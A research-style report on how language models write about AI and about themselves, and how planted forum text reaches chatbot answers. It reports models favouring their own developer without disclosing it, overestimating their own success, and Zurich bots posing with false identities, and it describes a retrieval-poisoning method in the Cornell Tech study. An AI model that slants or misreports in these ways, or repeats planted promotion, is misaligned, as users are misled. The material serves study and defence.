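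However, the prevailing wage isn't necessarily what a job pays. Two jobs with the same occupation, state and wage level will have similar prevailing wages even if employers pay AI specialists more, so some of the 10% may be accurate. Swapping whole titles also changes more than the word "AI", because a title can suggest seniority or a different kind of work.

In the third experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and certificates US college programs awarded in a year. Trabelsi and colleagues compared 304 yearly records for AI programs with 304 for similar computing programs, such as computer science and cybersecurity. They gave the models the previous year's total if it existed. They then divided each estimate by the true count, after adding one to both because some programs had awarded nothing. This ratio was 28% higher for AI programs, with a confidence interval from 13% to 46%.

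About a third of the records had a true count of zero, and guessing one for those doubles the ratio. Among programs with a record for the previous year, the difference was about 15%.

All 11 models leaned towards AI in both the salary and the degree experiments. But none of the three experiments measured how well the models think AI systems work. A model could recommend a career in AI because AI systems fail often and companies need people to fix them.

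### The model's own developer

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour the company that made them. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly higher probabilities when the company was Google.

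In another test, closer to a product review, Betley and colleagues gave coding agents four answers to each question, all written by one model but randomly labelled as coming from four different models. An unbiased grader would choose each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's Codex treated these two labels equally on proofs but favoured GPT-4o on general questions. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias in both on general questions. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results do not fairly rank the companies.

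The preference can depend on which model the instructions say it is. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o to rate the safety of a medical chatbot for a hospital on a seven-point scale:

| What the instructions told GPT-4o | Chatbot built on GPT | Chatbot built on Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| It is ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| It is Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 |

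Chatbots normally receive hidden instructions that state their identity, so someone who asks ChatGPT to compare itself with Gemini may get an answer that favors ChatGPT. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, correctly told that it was Gemini, rated a chatbot built on Claude as slightly safer than one built on Gemini. Both models are now old.

A comparison posted online can therefore favour a company even if nobody paid for it and the person who posted it didn't intend it to. The model's answer may not disclose this bias. When Betley and colleagues asked models for research to help a user decide on a job offer from another AI company, most mentioned a possible bias in less than 1% of answers. Claude Fable 5 was the exception, mentioning one in 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic.

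### Accuracy about their own abilities

Models tend to overestimate their own success, which is the tendency most directly relevant to reliability. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, then had them try. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could solve.

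Only some of the models made better decisions after experiencing failure. In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model a series of nine tasks, paying a notional dollar for success and charging one for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. After seeing its own results, Claude Sonnet 3.5 began turning down about half the tasks, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before. All the models still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time.

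The newest models in these tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, and the researchers turned off both models' reasoning for both experiments. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also found systematic overconfidence in AI agents. A survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), reports that smaller models are overconfident on most kinds of task and larger ones mainly on difficult tasks.

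An agent's overconfidence could affect testimony when people let it describe its own work. If a developer posts an agent's summary of a bug fix without testing the fix, the post presents the agent's overconfident estimate as a user's experience.

### Descriptions that are out of date

A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, often many months before its release. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), GPT-5.1 became abruptly less accurate on forecasting questions about events after September 2024, while human forecasters found the earlier and later questions about equally hard. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, so without web search, its knowledge of AI was 14 months old at release.

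Models do not reliably warn users that their knowledge may be out of date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes a model that gave health guidance based on outdated thresholds without expressing uncertainty. It also notes that models may state a cutoff date that is too early, yet invent events from well after their training ended.

These studies cover news and general facts, not AI. But AI changes faster than most subjects, and old information about it will usually understate what current systems can do. For example, a model with training data up to late 2025 could correctly report METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers by 19%, but its training data would not include METR's current view that AI probably speeds them up.

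Old data can also make a product look better than it is. A model trained before March 2026 would have no data on the faults that made Claude Code worse that spring. Web search can correct both kinds of error if it finds current pages.

### Trust and alarm

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) is the closest test of whether models overstate AI's reliability in general. Eight models rated their trust in algorithms and human experts on 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. In mid-2024 every model gave human experts higher average ratings, by 5 to 31 points on a 100-point scale. Calling the algorithm an "LLM agent" lowered its rating further.

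When they had to bet on either a human expert or an algorithm, most of the models did the opposite and chose the algorithm more often, even though each was the better predictor in half the trials. Bo and colleagues had shown them ten past predictions by each, with the outcomes. One of the two was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. When the task was predicting students' performance, for instance, the models bet on the algorithm 70% of the time.

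Both results were weaker when the researchers repeated the tests in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5. The average gap in trust was close to zero, the models rated algorithms higher more often than before, and the bets mostly followed the track records. A leaning measured in one generation of models may therefore shrink or reverse in the next.

Models are less favourable to AI on catastrophic risk. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question. But the researchers' mean was higher (16%, against 10% for the models) because some researchers gave very high estimates.

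The models also agreed with one another far more closely than the researchers did. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Kauk thinks the models probably echo their training data, which may include published polls of experts. Someone who reads similar estimates in posts by several models could easily mistake them for a consensus of independent judges.

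A high estimate of this risk does not imply that AI is unreliable in everyday use. In 88% of answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause, which assumes very capable systems. The same text can therefore be alarming about AI's future and still overstate how well today's products work.

Developers also train models to express uncertainty and include warnings about their mistakes. This could offset some of the overconfidence, but users can delete the warnings before posting the text.

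### A preference for machine-written text

Models also tend to choose things described by a model over things described by a person. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between two descriptions of the same product or research paper, one by a person and one by a model, and the final version, published in 2025, added film summaries. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the study's results and found that the five models tested chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges.

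For research papers, better writing may explain part of the preference, because human judges in the 2024 version also chose GPT-4's abstracts 60% of the time. Some models strongly tended to choose whichever text came first. Since the researchers showed every pair in both orders, this tendency would mostly have hidden a preference rather than created one.

Żatuchin found no clear sign that models favour their own writing over that of other models. The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Other models may therefore judge a review about as favourably as the model that helped write it.

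This preference could affect which opinions about AI a model passes on, even though it is not itself an opinion about AI. For example, a chatbot asked to pick the most useful reviews of an AI product might favour the machine-written ones. The software that finds pages for chatbots can also favour machine-written text. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which search systems that match texts by meaning favoured machine-written passages over human-written ones with the same content.

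### What researchers have found in posted text

Machine-written websites have a more positive tone than human-written ones, and detectors flag favourable software reviews as machine-written more often than unfavourable ones. Neither finding is specific to text about AI. The most detailed evidence comes from *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), which analysed over 125,000 paper-review pairs from machine-learning conferences.

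At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than unassisted reviews of the same paper. The difference was 0.24 points on a ten-point scale for papers written without AI and 0.34 for AI-assisted papers. For weak papers, which another human reviewer had scored at 3 or below, the difference was 0.4 to 0.5 points, and for strong papers it disappeared. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the difference was larger for AI-assisted papers mainly because more of them were weak, not because the reviews favoured machine-written text.

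Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review ICLR 2025 papers on its own, to separate the model's leniency from that of the reviewers who use it. GPT-4o gave papers written without AI scores 1.6 points higher than human reviewers did, and it gave almost every paper a 6 or 7, regardless of quality.

GPT-4o was generous as a reviewer, but when it was given the existing reviews and asked for a final decision, it accepted only 44 of 230 papers, while the conference had accepted 107. Its leaning depended on the task, so a preference for AI in career advice or salary estimates may not carry over to product reviews.

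## Does machine-written testimony change what people believe about AI?

Nobody knows, because no one appears to have published an experiment measuring people's trust in an AI system, or their use of it, after they read machine-written reviews or comments about it. Most of the evidence is indirect and concerns politics or ordinary apps. Machine-written political messages can shift opinions by a few points, and short texts about the faults of AI can lower trust in it. An effect is therefore plausible, but its size and even direction are uncertain.

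### Experiments on texts about AI

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested how reading that ChatGPT is politically biased affects its ability to persuade. In the study, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with a version of ChatGPT instructed to change their minds. Some participants first read a short text saying that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of the text included a picture of Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

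Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the group that read nothing beforehand, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, in the group that saw the strongest text. Participants who saw that text also wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT. The text lowered their general trust in AI chatbots too, but only by a tenth of a standard deviation, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile of trust to about the 46th.

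Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, found a larger effect. They randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of language models, then asked how much they trusted the models for health information. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move a person with average trust to about the 33rd percentile. Cards about health risks lowered it further, and people who knew less about AI lost more trust.

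The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a language model, even where they lowered trust. Participants still preferred language models to web search for emotional companionship, whichever cards they saw.

Both effects may be larger than those a forum post would produce. Zhou and colleagues made participants wait five seconds on each card, rate its importance and write down their thoughts, while someone choosing an app may only skim a few reviews. Both experiments tested criticism but not praise, and neither compared texts by people with texts by models. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that, in a related experiment, messages about language models had "nuanced" effects on people's reliance on them.

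### Persuasion by language models

Research on politics compares human and machine authors directly. Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* describes three experiments that Hui Bai and colleagues ran with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Participants rated their support for a policy before and after reading a short message about it. Messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 raised support by a few points on a 100-point scale, about as much as messages by ordinary people did.

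If reviews work the same way, a machine-written review is no more persuasive than a person's. But one person with a language model can produce hundreds in an afternoon, so the number of reviews could matter more than who or what wrote them.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more so. Both worked mainly by getting the models to make more factual claims, and both made those claims less accurate.

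Much of this persuasion happened in conversation. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a short message it had written, and talking with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than reading one of its messages. Most reviews are like the short messages, because the reader can't argue with them. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no clear advantage for conversation over a generic message, but their studies were much smaller and could have missed an advantage of this size.

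Newer models may not make short messages much more persuasive. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) found that larger models had an advantage mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, which leaves little to gain from making them even larger. Conversation may be different, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than human experts in that setting. A program that answers follow-up questions in a forum thread could therefore have more influence than one that only posts reviews.

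Results from politics may overstate or understate the effect of machine-written testimony on beliefs about AI products. The commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* points out that real American campaigns often have an average effect of zero, even though people in experiments reliably respond to political messages. Outside an experiment, people can ignore a message or see an opposing one. But the commentary suggests that opinions on specific, less prominent questions are easier to change than party loyalty. Someone who has never used a coding assistant probably has no firm opinion on how often it fails, so a few reviews could sway them more than a few messages about gun laws would.

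*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that reading a general warning before talking with a language model can reduce how much it persuades people. Readers of reviews usually get no such warning, and most can't recognise a short machine-written review on their own.

### The Zurich test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion outside the laboratory. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, they secretly posted about 1,700 machine-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The topics were mostly social and political, not the reliability of AI.

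The forum's members award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In a draft, the researchers reported that 9% to 18% of their comments earned one, depending on how the model wrote them, compared with about 3% of comments by ordinary members. They concluded that the models were three to six times as persuasive as people. Ho reports in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that they later decided not to publish the results.

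The researchers tried to change the opinions of people who had not agreed to take part. The university's ethics committee had given them non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, which forbade undisclosed AI comments. The bots posed as, among others, a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Alpert and Adams (2025) write in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* that the researchers also began tailoring replies to guesses about each person's age, race, gender, politics and location without seeking approval for the change. The researchers told the models that the forum's users had consented.

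The researchers argued that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. That is a real problem for research on persuasion, but their test was too weak to solve it:

- Alpert and Adams note that it did not control for other bots, trolls, deleted posts or the way the forum's reward system works. Some of the people who seemed to change their minds may have been bots themselves.
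- The researchers started with 34 accounts, and Reddit hid the posts of 21 within two weeks. The results therefore come mainly from the accounts that escaped detection.
- People post on r/changemyview because they are willing to reconsider an opinion, so they may be easier to persuade than other readers.
- The ordinary members chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make. The gap between 3% and 18% may partly reflect that.

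The false identities make the test more relevant to testimony than most research on political messages is. A bot that claims to have lived through something relies on readers taking its word, as a fake review does. But the draft's main comparison does not separate the effect of the invented experiences from that of the arguments, so it can't show whether the false testimony was what changed people's minds.

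### Fake reviews that helped the apps they attacked

Reviews can affect what people choose, but not always in the direction the reviewers intend. *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* (Gu, Cao and Fang, 2026) covers 40,570 apps and 58 million reviews from Apple's App Store in China between November 2018 and October 2019. Apple had removed about 10% of the reviews, and the researchers classified 86% of the removed reviews as manipulated, meaning someone had posted or paid for them to promote or damage an app.

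When an app's manipulated five-star reviews doubled, it rose 11.1% in the sales rankings within a week, or about 82 places. It still rose 9.2%, or about 68 places, when its manipulated one-star reviews doubled. Gu and colleagues suggest that readers recognised many of the fake one-star reviews, whose wording differed more from genuine reviews than that of fake praise. Readers could then dismiss the criticism, while the extra reviews still made the app more visible. The effect turned negative after about a month, as Apple removed the reviews, and could take up to six months to disappear.

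The study covers all kinds of apps, and people wrote these reviews years before ChatGPT. It also can't fully rule out other explanations for the rise. For example, competitors may be more likely to attack an app that is already becoming popular, so the attacks could precede a rise they didn't cause.

Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that machine-written criticism of an AI product makes people use it less. It might make the product better known. But the explanation for the result depends on readers recognising fake criticism, and Meng and colleagues found that readers often mistook negative machine-written reviews for real ones. If language models have removed the clumsy wording that gave fake criticism away, criticism that would have helped an app in 2019 could hurt it now.

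A rise in the rankings also doesn't show what people believe. Someone may download a chatbot because they keep seeing its name, while still thinking that it makes many mistakes. Gu and colleagues found weaker effects for paid apps and for apps other than games, perhaps because people choose those more carefully. Many AI tools are not games, but their basic versions are often free, so it is hard to say whether the effects would be weaker for them too.

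### What people believe about AI

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 people in the United States, in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, conducted the poll. One would expect public opinion to be more favourable than this if machine-written text about AI is mostly favourable and has a large effect.

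Question wording doesn't explain why surveys find more negative than positive views of AI among Americans. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys, and all five had this result. They recruited people at random, which makes it hard for fake respondents to get in. In a separate Quinnipiac University question, 73% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

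Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries, as Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*.

People can also become more worried about AI without trusting it much less. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time barely changed, from 22% to 21%. Polls on the pace of AI or its threat to humanity are therefore weak evidence of what people think of its reliability.

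The timing doesn't fit a large effect of machine-written text either. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel:

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
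| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, when very little of the web was machine-written. It then stayed almost level while the machine-written share of the web grew several times over. Other surveys show a different recent trend. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, especially among young adults.

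None of this rules out a small effect. Suppose one favourable machine-written post raises the share of its readers who trust AI by three percentage points, and a fifth of adults read such a post. Trust among all adults would rise by 0.6 points, far less than the AP-NORC poll's margin of error of 2.9 points. Opinion might have been slightly more negative without the machine-written text. Machine-written criticism of AI, such as the posts against data centers, could also offset some of the praise, although the known campaigns reached few people.

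### What developers believe

Software developers use AI more than most people and can often test its output themselves. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 14,304 respondents described how far they trust AI at work:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
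| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

Stack Overflow presents this as a jump from 31% with some trust in 2025 to more than 87% in 2026, but the two surveys offered different answers. The 2025 survey asked about the accuracy of AI tools in general, which 46% distrusted and 33% trusted, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). A developer who checks everything could have chosen "distrust" in 2025 and "trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind. The respondents also aren't a random sample. Our World in Data notes that frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey.

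The share of developers with a favourable view of AI is easier to compare, and it rose from 60% to 62%. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports 71% among daily users. Many developers like these tools but trust only the output they can check, and testimony probably has less effect on people who check the output.

### Personal use, news and employers

People who use AI more often in their personal lives trust it more. In a November 2025 survey of 1,090 American adults, reported in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 80% of daily users had some or a lot of trust in information from AI, compared with 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who had never used it.

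This doesn't prove that using AI creates trust, because people who distrust AI may avoid it. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in a year, but trust stayed level. The pattern also seems to reverse when countries are compared. Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

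A small experiment provides some evidence that an AI system's performance affects how much people trust it. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people judged plans produced by a language model and by conventional planning software. Whether the plans were correct affected trust most, while the model's explanations had little effect. This fits the weak link between ChatGPT's reputation and university students' trust in it, though users can only respond to errors they notice.

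News is another likely influence. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report growing concern that powerful models could escape human control, and note that leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown. Those statements come from named people and reach a national audience, so they probably affect opinion more than an anonymous website with few readers. None of these polls measured how much any news story changed people's minds.

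Few people turn to their employers for information about AI, but employers may still influence what people believe by deciding which tools their staff use and whom to replace. NORC found that the share of adults who use AI daily at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was the loss of jobs to AI, including his own. People can have this fear without thinking AI is unreliable, since a self-driving truck can replace a driver only if it works.

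### An experiment that could isolate the effect

To separate machine-written testimony from these influences, researchers would have to decide at random who reads it. They could choose an AI tool, such as one that transcribes meetings, and measure how often it makes a serious mistake on a fixed set of recordings. They would then recruit people who had never used it and divide them into five groups. Four would read reviews of the tool:

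- favourable reviews by people
- favourable reviews by a language model
- critical reviews by people
- critical reviews by a language model

The fifth group would read about an unrelated product. The human reviewers would have used the tool, and the model would receive the same facts they reported. Otherwise, a difference between the groups might come from what the reviews said rather than who or what wrote them. Each group would need many different reviews so that a few unusually good ones didn't determine the result.

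Every participant would estimate how many serious mistakes the tool makes in 100 recordings. Because the researchers know the true number, they could tell whether the reviews made people's beliefs more accurate, which they couldn't learn by asking about trust. Participants would then use the tool in a task that paid them for correct transcripts, and could spend time checking its output. The number of checks would show whether the reviews had also changed their behaviour. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

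The experiment would have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 15.7/*d*² people per group. An effect of 0.45, like that of the risk cards, would require about 78 people per group. An effect of 0.10, like that of the text about ChatGPT's political bias, would require about 1,570 per group, or 7,850 in total. Detecting a difference of 0.05 between human-written and machine-written reviews would require about 6,300 per group.

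A second version could vary the number of reviews, giving some people one machine-written review and others ten that appear to come from different users. This would test whether many reviews, which language models can easily produce, influence people more than a single review does.

Participants would have to agree beforehand to read reviews that might be invented, and learn afterwards which ones were. The warning could make them more suspicious than ordinary readers, so the experiment might underestimate the effect. A review site could avoid this problem without posting anything false by randomly reordering its existing reviews, after telling users that it runs such tests. Order can matter in online shopping, where *First Impressions* (2026) finds that the placement of AI summaries affects their influence. The site could then compare downloads and cancellations between visitors who saw mostly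 machine-written reviews first and those who saw mostly human ones, provided that the two kinds of review had similar ratings and a detector of machine-written text had proved accurate on that site.

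## How does planted text reach chatbot answers?

Planted text can reach chatbot answers quickly through retrieval, when a chatbot searches the web to answer a question. In simulated attacks on three research agents, adding about 13 words to one web page put an invented product or business into 22% to 37% of the agents' reports on the topic. The topics included restaurants, dating apps and antivirus software. No one seems to have run such a test on questions about which AI tool to trust.

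### From question to answer

Retrieval usually works in five steps:

1. The model either searches the web or answers from what it learned in training.
2. If it searches, it turns the question into one or more search queries.
3. A search engine ranks pages and returns their addresses with short extracts. Some systems also fetch the full pages.
4. Software selects passages and gives them to the model along with the question.
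5. The model writes an answer and may cite some of the pages.

Planted text can be lost at any step before it reaches an answer. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, gave two OpenAI models 1,000 questions based on posts in Reddit advice forums. When the models could choose whether to search, GPT-5 searched for 20% of the questions and GPT-4o-mini for 3.6%. A model may also narrow the search in advance. Willison (2026) believes, from experimenting with ChatGPT, that its search tool accepts a query, a time window and a list of sites.

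Citations include only a small share of the pages a search returns. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues asked AI systems 117 questions about physical products (*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, 2026). Through OpenAI's API, the interface for software developers, search returned an average of 37 pages per question, and the answer cited about three.

*ChatGPT searched one subreddit by name* (Fernandez, 2026) summarises a log from one ChatGPT account, reported in *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026). For the query "best ai live chat support software", ChatGPT fetched 221 pages, 84 of them from Reddit, but cited none of the Reddit pages. Four days later, a different question led it to search a single subreddit by name, going back ten years, and six of its eight citations came from that subreddit. Outsiders can't tell whether the 84 uncited pages affected the first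 answer.

Planted text reaches chatbot answers faster through retrieval than through training, and it is easier to remove. Reddit users have found that posts can rank highly on Google within minutes, according to 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google*. If moderators delete a post, chatbots should stop finding it once search engines update their indexes. Text that enters pretraining usually takes months to reach users, and a developer can't simply delete it from a finished model.

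### How one comment can pass for general opinion

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) added one sentence to the extract from a Reddit thread about food in Austin, Texas. The sentence recommended Sol Azteca, an invented restaurant. The deep-research agent's report then called Sol Azteca "highly recommended". A reader would probably assume that many people recommend it, but the only recommendation was the added sentence.

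Goyal and colleagues studied how Reddit Answers, Reddit's own AI search feature, selects and rewrites comments. They asked it 10,000 questions three times each and compared the comments it used with the others in the same threads. The typical comment it used had a higher score than 91% of its thread and appeared 1.2 hours after the original post. The typical unused comment had a higher score than 45% of its thread and appeared after 5.9 hours. Reddit Answers also favoured formal language over accounts of personal experience, and it rewrote most of the accounts it did use out of the first person. Words such as "I" and "my" fell from 3.3% of the text in the quoted comments to 0.06% in the answers.

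If a user writes, "My transcription tool got two drug names wrong last week," an answer might turn this into "The tool can misspell drug names", which no longer shows that one person reported two errors. The preference for formal language may also favor machine-written comments, which on Reddit seem to draw fewer parallels with the writer's own life, but Goyal and colleagues did not test this.

Few readers follow the citation and see that it leads to a single comment. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites research in which people clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of their visits to pages with a summary.

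### Companies that plant posts

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, restricted discussion of peptides and hormone replacement therapy to weekly threads. They wrote that "companies are using us for AEO", meaning answer engine optimization, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

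According to PPC Land (2026), they saw accounts ask vague questions on which everyone had an opinion, such as whether vitamin D deserves its hype. Once a thread was popular, other accounts mentioned a brand in passing. Many of these accounts had posted on unrelated subjects before, which made them look like ordinary users, and some belonged to real people whom companies paid.

A moderator later gave 404 Media an example, which it published in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Someone had asked for advice about cholesterol and attached screenshots from an app for tracking peptide doses. After others replied, the person added a link to the app. The moderator believes the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments.

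The moderators inferred all this from patterns in the posts. Their account does not show that any chatbot repeated a planted claim, or how many of the posts came from a language model.

The firms' advertising is better evidence of machine writing. According to PPC Land, one firm, RedRover, offers "an army of agents publishing blog content and reddit posts". An earlier service, ReplyGuy, called itself "the AI that plugs your product on Reddit", and one of its examples promoted AnySpeech, a text-to-voice product. That example is close to machine-written testimony about an AI product, though ReplyGuy aimed to influence Google's rankings and Reddit banned most of the accounts it displayed.

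Reddit is an attractive target because anyone can post there and its threads look like independent opinion. Google and OpenAI have also had agreements to use its data since 2024, and Google's is reportedly worth about $60 million a year.

### How often chatbots cite Reddit

Most figures on how often chatbots cite Reddit come from companies that sell marketing or analytics, which benefit if clients think such citations matter. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) reports that Reddit came second to YouTube in the marketing platform Profound's count of over a billion citations. GrowByData's *Reddit gets 7% of retail AI Overview citations* covers AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above some search results. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) uses data from Promptwatch, which tracks AI answers for paying clients. *Measuring Google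 AI Overviews* (2026) is an independent count.

| Source of the figure | Commercial interest | What it covers | Reddit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profound, in Axios | Yes | Perplexity, autumn 2025 | 6.3% of citations |
| GrowByData | Yes | AI Overviews on retail products, April to June 2026 | 7.1% of citations |
| Promptwatch, in Axios | Yes | ChatGPT Search, 18 July to 7 August 2026 | 3.8% of citations |
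| Promptwatch, in Axios | Yes | ChatGPT Search, mid-August 2026 | 0.5% of citations |
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | No | AI Overviews | Below 2.8% of citations |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | No | AI Overviews on physical products, September 2026 | 35% of answers with sources |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | No | Gemini on physical products | 8% of answers with sources |
| Goyal and colleagues | No | Two OpenAI models on advice questions | 0.4% of citations |

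The figures of 35% and 7.1% are roughly consistent. AI Overviews cited about five sites each, so a site that appears in 35% of them receives about 7% of the citations. The independent audit therefore supports the company's figure for shopping questions on Google.

The 0.4% figure is less certain, because Goyal and colleagues used OpenAI's API. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the ChatGPT website and the API shared on average only 12% of their cited sites for the same question.

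If Promptwatch's figures are right, they show how quickly the value of a planted post can change, but the company could not rule out a fault in its data collection. Willison looked for a new instruction for ChatGPT to avoid Reddit and found none. Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* notes that an earlier drop had an unrelated cause.

Planted text can also reach chatbot answers through sites other than Reddit. *User First Intelligence* describes experiments in which AI search engines favoured independent publications over social media and companies' own sites. A site that looks like a news outlet, as Acutus did, might therefore be more useful to a company than a Reddit thread.

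Chatbots cite machine-written pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited sources through the detector Pangram, which classified about 16% as AI-generated. The figure covers machine-written text of any kind, and most of those pages may have nothing to do with answer engine optimization.

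### The Cornell Tech study

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech ran the most direct test of planted text. They used 176 questions on 11 topics and three open-source research agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations. For each agent and topic, they considered pages that the public can contribute to and chose the one the agent had retrieved most often, usually a Reddit thread. Before the agent received the extract from that page, their software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business, so they posted nothing on the real web.

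| Agent | Retrieved the altered page | Named the invented product, if retrieved | Named it, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The study's widely quoted range of 38% to 51% covers only cases where the agent retrieved the altered page, so the last column is a better guide to the overall risk.

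Longer pages did little to protect the agents from planted text. When the agents received full Reddit threads with a longer planted passage at the end, they still named the product in 30% to 53% of the reports for which they had retrieved an altered thread. In a separate test with 460 questions about supplements, one agent recommended a made-up compound in 10% of its reports.

Several choices probably made the attacks easier than they would be in practice. The researchers picked topics for which people often rely on forums, and chose pages from the agents' own search records, which an outsider would not have. They assumed moderators would leave the text in place. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote all the reports. A mention could be one item in a list of real products.

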